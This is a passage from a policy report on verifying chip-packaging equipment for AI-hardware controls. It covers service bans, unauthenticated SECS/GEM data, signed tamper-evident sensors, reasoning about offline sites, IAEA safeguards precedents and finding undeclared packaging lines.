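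This argument has weaknesses. It rests on one author's account of the logs, and a Chinese toolmaker that obtained them would still have to decode them and build a better scanner. That could take many years, whereas a repaired scanner is useful the same week. The advocates have the stronger case if scanners really do fail within a year without ASML, but if local engineers can keep them running, China would get both the chips and the data.

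Both sides have less evidence about bonders than about scanners. No vendor-only logs are documented for bonders, so a service ban may not cut off any hidden data. It is also unclear how much bonders depend on their vendors, so a ban might not stop many of them. The vendor would certainly lose regular contact with the machines, and that contact is more valuable to a monitor than it is in the debate about scanners.

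### Denying service or keeping sight of the machines

Suppose the ban covers 100 foreign bonders in Chinese plants, and a vendor's engineer saw each one at least once a year before the ban. The table shows how many would still be running three years after the engineers left, for different annual rates of failure from lack of service. These rates are assumptions, and the last column again uses the ceiling of 200 accelerators a day for each bonder.

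| Share failing each year | Still running after three years | Seen by the vendor | Ceiling, accelerators a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, service continues | 100 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 5 per cent | 86 | 0 | About 17,100 |
| 20 per cent | 51 | 0 | About 10,200 |
| 50 per cent | 12 or 13 | 0 | About 2,500 |

If half the machines fail each year, the ban removes most of the capacity, and losing the ability to monitor the rest may be acceptable. If only 5 per cent fail, nearly all the capacity remains, but the vendor can no longer monitor it. The vendor's register of machines would also become less accurate with every unreported move.

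The choice therefore depends on how long a bonder runs without the vendor's help. Vendors could estimate this but have not published a figure. A negotiator could ask for the repair history of machines whose owners let their service contracts lapse.

The MATCH Act is meant to slow China's chip industry without China's consent, so its sponsors have little use for what service engineers observe. An agreement that China had joined would instead allow some packaging and forbid the rest. The parties could then offer service in return for openness, and a general service ban would remove both that incentive and the engineers who could check the declared machines.

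The House committee's version would allow a compromise, because it requires a licence for servicing but does not expressly order officials to refuse one. A licence could require the engineer to read the serial number on the frame, note the building and report the placement counter, if the machine has one. None of the published versions includes such a condition. The Chinese owner might reject the condition, or its government might forbid the data to leave the country, but the plant would then go without repairs.

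Even a generous exchange of this kind would work best on machines the owner has already declared. A party with a few undeclared bonders could have its declared ones officially serviced, order extra parts for them and use those parts to keep the undeclared ones running. The vendor could look for this by comparing each plant's parts orders with its machines' running hours. If a plant with ten declared bonders ordered enough heating elements for thirteen, inspectors would have a reason to ask about undeclared machines.

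## Disconnected tools, false data and ways to authenticate readings

A chipmaker that disconnects a bonder from its vendor gives up quick repairs, but the bonder keeps working. If the bonder stays connected, a monitor still has to decide whether to trust its readings, because they pass through the chipmaker's network.

### Why a bonder needs no outside connection

A bonder needs electricity, chips and a stored recipe. In the wire bonders that Liu and Li studied, a built-in controller controls pressure, temperature and movement, and bonding starts when an operator presses the RUN button. None of this depends on the factory computer, and a machine may start up with its link to that computer switched off. It seems safe to infer that thermocompression bonders and grinders can also run in isolation, since a memory maker would be unlikely to buy a machine that stopped whenever an internet connection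 failed.

Air gaps, meaning no network connection to the outside world, are also ordinary practice. Aki Fujimura, who runs the software company D2S, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2020 that the network for production machines is often physically separate from the office network and from any machine with outside access. Ryan Bond of Intel said in the same article that each chipmaker imposes its own security rules on vendors. A monitor therefore has no common standard for judging whether an isolated bonder is suspicious.

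When a bonder is connected, its readings typically pass through the factory computer, an archive and a gateway before reaching the vendor or the monitor. The chipmaker controls every stage inside the plant, so it can withhold, shorten or change a file. A vendor that receives its data by the same route will have the same gaps and errors. A reading can serve as independent evidence only if it is protected before it enters the chipmaker's network.

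### SECS/GEM messages carry no proof of origin

Messages between bonders or grinders and a factory computer do not have that protection. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025), a proposal for a secure version of the HSMS transport standard, states that HSMS has no features for secure communication and leaves messages vulnerable to spying, tampering and impersonation. Neither the machine nor the factory computer can verify the other's identity.

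The proposed version would add Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that protects most websites, and leave the messages unchanged. Its sponsors hoped for approval in February 2026, but SEMI's *Information & Control North America TC Chapter Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the first ballot failed that month. A second failed in the spring on a minor procedural point. PDF Solutions, which co-leads the task force, reports strong agreement on the technical direction but continuing debate over how a machine should respond when authentication fails. SEMI then scheduled a third ballot for August and September, with a decision due in mid-October.

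Even if the standard passes, it will solve only part of a monitor's problem. TLS lets the factory computer check that a message came from the right machine and did not change on the way. But TLS leaves no signature on the stored record, so a monitor who receives a copy a month later can't tell whether somebody has edited it. Old machines will also stay in use. Factory software from 2000 still works with a machine built in 2025, and the proposal cites this as a strength of HSMS, but the same long service life means that unprotected connections will remain for many years.

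The identity check on EDA, the newer data channel, lets the machine identify who is reading but gives the reader no lasting proof of where the data came from. E132 is the standard for that check. A version in use in 2020 did not require the data to be encrypted and assumed a network free of attackers, such as one inside a closed factory. A monitor can't assume that, because the factory's owner is the party under inspection.

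Chipmakers want better evidence about their machines for their own purposes. In a 2026 article for SEMI, Fahad Golra of the equipment-software supplier Agileo Automation argues that a vendor's declaration at delivery is no longer enough, and that machines should regularly report which programs are running, which accounts exist and what changed during maintenance. A monitor could use these reports to detect that someone had replaced a bonder's software since the last inspection. A draft extension of the E191 standard would add much of this information, but PDF Solutions describes support for it as uncertain.

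### Four ways a record can mislead

A monitor can receive no data, incomplete data, false data, or true data from the wrong machine. Each calls for a different remedy.

| Deception | What the monitor receives | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | A duty to connect, and a visit when readings stop |
| Omission | True readings with some missing | Numbered records and running totals |
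| Altered readings | A complete record with false values | Signatures made inside the sensor |
| Substituted machine | True readings from a machine other than the one named | A seal that fixes the sensor to one machine, and a visit |

Omission is the easiest to explain away, because factories routinely discard or never collect much of what their machines can report. Substitution is the hardest to detect remotely, because all the readings are genuine and have valid signatures.

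No public case describes any of these deceptions at a packaging plant, but they are generally possible with a remote instrument on someone else's property.

### When silence is informative

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 packaging sites, 2 per cent of them (20) cheat, and every cheating site keeps its machines offline. If the agreement lets sites choose whether to connect, many honest ones will stay offline for security. If 40 per cent of the 980 honest sites do so, 392 of them will be offline along with the 20 cheating sites. A monitor who picks one of these 412 sites at random has about a 5 per cent chance of finding a cheat.

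If the agreement instead requires every site to connect, and faults keep only 1 per cent of honest sites from doing so, about ten honest sites are silent along with the same 20 cheats. The chance that a silent site is cheating rises to about 67 per cent. Silence is now stronger evidence of cheating because honest sites no longer have an ordinary reason for it.

| Assumptions, for 1,000 sites | Honest sites offline | Cheats offline | Chance that an offline site is a cheat |
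|---|---|---|---|
| Connection optional, 2 per cent cheat | 392 | 20 | About 5 per cent |
| Connection required, 2 per cent cheat | About 10 | 20 | About 67 per cent |
| Connection required, 0.2 per cent cheat | About 10 | 2 | About 17 per cent |
| Connection required, 2 per cent cheat, half of them online with false data | About 10 | 10 | About 50 per cent |

All these rates are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If cheating is ten times rarer than assumed, five out of six silent sites are not cheating, even under a strict duty to connect. An agreement should therefore treat silence as a reason for a visit, not as proof of a violation.

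The longer a site stays offline, the more likely it is to be cheating. If honest sites repair nine out of ten faults within a week, only about one honest site is still offline on the eighth day. If 20 cheating sites are also offline, the probability that any given offline site is cheating is about 95 per cent. A rule that gives sites a week to restore the link and sends inspectors on the eighth day would spare most honest sites a visit. The calculation fails if many sites lose their links for a shared reason, such as an earthquake or a damaged cable.

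The main weakness of a duty to connect is that a cheat that expects a visit when it goes silent has a reason to stay online and send false readings. In the last row of the table, ten cheats are among about 980 connected sites, and nothing distinguishes them from the others. A duty to connect is therefore of limited use unless the monitor can also authenticate the data.

### From a reading to evidence

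Authentication should start as close to the measurement as possible. A sensor with its own small computer can combine each reading with the sensor's identity, the time and a record number, then sign the result with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record came from that sensor and has not been changed since, even if it has passed through many of the chipmaker's computers.

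Numbering the records exposes omissions, and including a running total limits what withholding records can hide. Suppose a bonder signs one record an hour. Record 412 gives a total of 1,204,000 placements, and the next record to arrive is number 415, with a total of 1,207,000. The monitor knows that two records are missing and that the machine placed 3,000 chips over those three hours, though not how many it placed in each hour.

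A signature proves which sensor produced a reading, but not that the sensor was attached to the right machine or measuring the right thing, so the sensor also needs physical protection. A tamper-indicating enclosure, which nobody can open without leaving a visible or electronic trace, protects both the sensor and its secret key. Scher and Thiergart describe the same weak point in AI chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its position.

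One proposal would put a security processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. This would be excessive for a bonder, because a false alarm could put an honest plant's machine out of production. The enclosure would only need to erase the key that signs the bonder's readings. The bonder would keep working, but its signed readings would stop, and an inspector would come to find out why. Technicians have to open a bonder for maintenance, so the enclosure should surround only the sensor and its signing computer.

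A chipmaker that held the signing key could sign false records, and if the monitor alone held it, the chipmaker could claim that the monitor had invented the evidence. The sensor can avoid both problems by generating its own secret key inside the enclosure and never releasing it. Both sides would watch the installation and record the public key.

The two sides can share control of the sensor's software and its detailed logs in a similar way. The sensor would accept a software update only if both had signed it, so neither could secretly change how it counts. Each side could hold half of the decryption key for logs that contain recipes, so nobody could read them unless both agreed. The agreement would need a rule for a chipmaker that refused to supply its half during a dispute, such as treating the refusal as a failed inspection.

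Inspectors also have to compare the records with the machines. An inspector who arrives unannounced can read the serial number on the frame, examine the seal and count placements for ten minutes. A bonder that makes 1,000 placements an hour should add about 167 to its signed total in that time. If the total rises by only 80, the sensor is missing about half the placements.

Such visits catch intermittent cheating only if they are frequent. If a plant falsifies a machine's count for 10 per cent of its working hours, one check at a random moment has a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and 20 such checks have an 88 per cent chance of catching it at least once. These figures assume the plant can't stop falsifying the count while the inspectors are still at the gate. If it can, inspectors who count placements on the day will find nothing and will have to rely on traces that remain from earlier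 days.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. For packaging, inspectors could start with serial numbers, stopwatches and seals while engineers develop the signing sensors.

### Checking the count against wafers, power and stacks

The traces from earlier days include wafers, electricity and finished products. Suppose a plant declares that it stacked the memory for 100 accelerators in a day but stacked enough for 200. On the earlier assumptions, it declares 9,600 placements, which need 15 to 19 wafers, but makes 19,200 and uses 30 to 38. It also ends the day with 1,600 finished stacks instead of 800.

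A plant that falsified its bond count would therefore also have to account for the extra wafers at the grinder and for 800 stacks a day leaving the building. Checking the stacks is the most promising option, because they go to an accelerator assembler that may be a different company in a different country. If the assembler's receipts exceed the memory maker's declared output, one of the two records is wrong.

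Power consumption gives a rougher check. If a bonder draws 5 kilowatts when bonding and 2 when idle, and makes 1,000 placements an hour, the declared work takes 9.6 hours and the machine uses about 77 kilowatt-hours that day. The real work takes 19.2 hours, which raises the day's use to about 106 kilowatt-hours. A meter on the bonder's own supply would easily show the difference, but the plant's total electricity bill would not. At a site that draws 10 megawatts, the extra 29 kilowatt-hours are about one part in 8,000 of the day's consumption. Like a record of productive hours, a power reading can't show how fast the machine was working.

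One practical advantage of a power meter is that the monitor can own it. The meter sits outside the bonder and works without the vendor's cooperation or access to recipes.

Cross-checks are valuable only if they are independent. If each of three independent checks has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a deception, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5 per cent. If all three draw on one archive that the chipmaker controls, a single consistent falsehood can defeat them all. A monitor should therefore prefer two records from different owners to ten from the same factory computer.

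### How nuclear inspectors authenticate remote readings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long experience with instruments in buildings that others control. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the agency as of 30 June 2025. In 2023, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and spent 14,302 days in the field. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

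The agency generally protects data at the instrument. A camera or radiation sensor works unattended in a sealed housing and authenticates its data before sending them over a cable that the operator can reach. At many sites, the data then go to the agency's headquarters in Vienna or a regional office through what the agency calls remote data transmission. The agency increasingly collects data directly from cameras and sensors, with fewer computers in between. Analysts compare the data with the state's declarations, and inspectors still visit to check the seals and equipment.

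The IAEA is replacing an older electronic seal with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had deployed in eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. The agency doesn't explain the seal's cryptography, but "asymmetric" presumably refers to the arrangement described above, with a secret key inside the device and a public key outside. A new passive seal lets inspectors check on the spot whether anyone has opened it, whereas many of the older ones had to be sent back to headquarters to be checked.

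Surveillance, measurement and sealing systems had an availability above 99.9 per cent in the year to June 2025, which the agency attributes to spare components, modular design and preventive maintenance. The agency calculates this figure from failures per use of a system, not from the share of sites offline, so it does not apply directly to the earlier probability example, but it suggests that honest sites could achieve a failure rate of 1 per cent. If the rate were 0.1 per cent, the probability that an offline site in that example was cheating would be about 95 per cent from the first day.

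This reliability is expensive. The agency's equipment register lists about 55,600 items, which cost more than €259 million and are in use at headquarters and in 59 states. Reviewing the output also takes labour, though software is reducing the work. By mid-2025, the agency had authorised automated analysis of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada.

The agency sometimes shares instruments with a state or a plant operator, an arrangement it calls joint use. National authorities have supplied cameras and other hardware for such systems, helped maintain them and written software to analyse the data. Sharing avoids duplicate equipment, but the inspected side may have bought, installed or repaired the instrument. The agency therefore has to authorise the equipment for joint use and needs its own way to authenticate the data. A shared placement counter on a bonder would raise the same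 issue.

Authentication can't make a state hand over genuine data. After February 2021, inspectors could not see the recordings from the IAEA's cameras in Iran, although the cameras kept running. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*, Iran said it would release the recordings if the parties restored the 2015 nuclear deal, and later asked the agency to remove the cameras. A memory maker could likewise let a sealed counter run for months, then refuse to release its records.

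A gap in monitoring is difficult to repair. Seals and cameras provide "continuity of knowledge", a chain of verification over time that breaks when someone removes them, according to a Georgia Tech article on inspectors' tools. After North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, outsiders had to rely on satellite images, traces of radioactive gas and seismic data. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. Chip packaging would leave even less to observe from outside, because stacking memory chips produces no radioactive gas or seismic signals.

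### What is different in a packaging plant

The nuclear agency brings or authorises instruments designed for its purpose, but a bonder's vendor designs sensors to make good joints, not to convince a suspicious outsider. A force sensor, for example, keeps the machine from cracking a chip. In the wire bonders that Liu and Li describe, the controller passes information to one software module that writes the SECS message and another that sends it over the network. A signature added at the network module would prove only what that module received, so if the controller held a false value, the machine would sign it.

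Moving the signature back to the vendor's own sensor would require a redesign by each bonder maker and complicate repairs, because a technician who replaced a worn sensor would have to register a new key with the monitor. The vendor would also remain a possible source of error or deception. A separate counter that belonged to the monitor would avoid most of these problems, and it could count chips as they arrive at the bonding position without reading force or temperature. No such counter is publicly documented for a bonder.

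Material also moves much faster in chip packaging than in spent fuel storage. Spent nuclear fuel can sit in one cask for years, so a seal on the lid provides most of the information an inspector needs. A bonder at full speed places a chip every 3.6 seconds, and workers or robots bring material in and out all day. At some storage sites, the agency uses a "laser curtain" to detect intrusions into a whole area instead of sealing each cask. A laser curtain across the door of a busy packaging hall would trigger constantly, but it might work better around a room of idle bonders that a party had promised not to use.

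Memory chips are also less distinctive than nuclear material. Instruments can identify uranium and plutonium by the radiation they emit, but an inspector has to recognise a stack of memory chips by its structure or markings.

Monitoring errors are less dangerous in chip packaging than in nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors worry about missing enough material for a single bomb, while a few undetected memory stacks would add very little to a state's computing power. Packaging monitors could therefore accept a larger margin of error, at least until a small amount of computing became enough to cause serious harm.

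### Reports that reveal less

Authentication makes data more believable but does not protect a chipmaker's secrets, such as recipes and production volumes. A plant can reveal less by reporting a total, answering a yes-or-no question, or sending a sealed commitment that it opens only in a dispute.

A total of signed placements protects recipes but still reveals the plant's output. The plant could send the total to the monitor just once a quarter, when it would be less useful to a competitor, but undeclared work could then continue for up to three months before the monitor saw the figure.

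A threshold report reveals less than a total. The sensor would sign only a statement that the day's count was below an agreed limit, such as 10,000 placements. A monitor could not tell whether the plant made 3,000 placements or 9,000. But a plant that declared 6,000 could make 4,000 more without crossing the limit, enough for about 41 accelerators a day. Setting the limit closer to the declared figure would allow fewer undeclared placements but reveal more about real production.

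In a sealed commitment, the plant keeps its log and sends the monitor a fingerprint of it, a short number calculated from the whole file. The monitor can't work out the log from the fingerprint, and any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint. If a dispute arises, the plant hands over the log and the monitor recalculates the fingerprint. A match shows that the log hasn't changed since the plant sent the fingerprint.

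The plant needs to mix a long random number into each fingerprint calculation. A daily count from one bonder has only about 24,000 possible values, so without the random number a monitor could try them all in less than a second and find the one that matched. The plant could also make a separate fingerprint for each hour. In a dispute about one night shift, it would reveal the counts for those eight hours and keep the other sixteen hidden.

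A commitment proves that a log existed when the commitment was made, but not that the log is accurate. It works best with signed readings, because the signature shows that the readings came from the sensor and the commitment establishes the date. It also gives no warning of cheating by itself, since the monitor doesn't see the log's contents until something else raises a suspicion.

A zero-knowledge proof would go further than any of these. It shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A plant might prove that its signed counts add up to no more than its declared output without disclosing either figure to the vendor or to rival states. Scher and Thiergart discuss zero-knowledge access to the activity of AI chips as one way to check how a data centre uses its hardware. They estimate that one hardware design could be ready for testing within two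 years, but they expect most of the verification methods in their report to need years of research. They don't propose a version for packaging machines.

| Measure | Where it stands | For bonders and grinders |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated remote readings and electronic seals | In routine use at nuclear sites | None documented |
| Instruments shared by inspector and operator | In use at nuclear sites | None documented |
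| Secure SECS/GEM connection | Draft standard; two ballots failed by spring 2026 | Would apply if vendors adopted it |
| Identity check for users of EDA | Published standard | Unclear whether bonders support EDA |
| Tamper-detecting security processor | Proposed for AI chips | Could inspire a signing sensor; not built |
| Totals and thresholds | Technically simple | Counts are an ordinary use of GEM; signed versions not documented |
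| Sealed commitments | Established technique in computing | No known use |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of activity | Proposed for AI chips | Not proposed in detail |

The items that already work come from nuclear inspection or general computing. A developer would have to combine them in a device that fits a bonder, survives its heat and vibration, and satisfies a memory maker's security staff. No public account describes a trial of such a device, but one on a few machines at a willing plant would show how often the seals gave false alarms and whether the counts matched the finished stacks.

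### A bonder that nobody declared

All these methods work only on machines the monitor already knows about. An undeclared bonder has no monitored sensor, registered key or seal, so it produces neither false readings nor gaps in data for the monitor to investigate. Stronger authentication at declared plants may even push a determined cheat towards an undeclared plant, because it makes work on a monitored machine harder to conceal than an undeclared machine.

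The nuclear agency has the same problem. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2024 the agency was still evaluating whether 61 states had undeclared nuclear material or activity, which does not mean it suspected all of them. The agency can use instruments and accounts to confirm that declared material is in its place, but it has to make a judgement about the whole country to conclude that nothing else exists.

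To make that judgement more systematic, the IAEA considers how a state could acquire material for a weapon and how long each route would take. Experts from member states helped it define a model undeclared facility and the equipment, knowledge and industrial base it would need. The agency then looks for signs of these in trade data, satellite images, open sources and visits to sites beyond the usual inspection points.

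Analysts could define a model of an undeclared packaging line in the same way. The line would need at least a bonder, a grinder, a dicing machine, test equipment, clean space, trained technicians and a supply of memory wafers. Analysts could look for a buyer collecting several of these without an obvious product. They could start with the bonders that vendors have sold but inspectors can't find.

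Some methods for finding hidden AI chips would work better than others for finding hidden packaging equipment. Scher and colleagues list supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence. Power monitoring works for large computing sites, but a few bonders would use too little power to stand out in an ordinary factory. Challenge inspections let inspectors demand access to a site that a party has not declared, but someone must identify the site first.

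People may be more likely than machines to supply that name. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and point to strong precedent for them. A hidden packaging line needs operators on every shift, technicians who can repair the bonders, and drivers who bring wafers and take stacks away. Interviews at declared plants could reach some of these people, because a new line would probably recruit its experienced staff there. The wafers may also come from a declared plant, in which case a shortage in its accounts could be the first sign of the hidden line.
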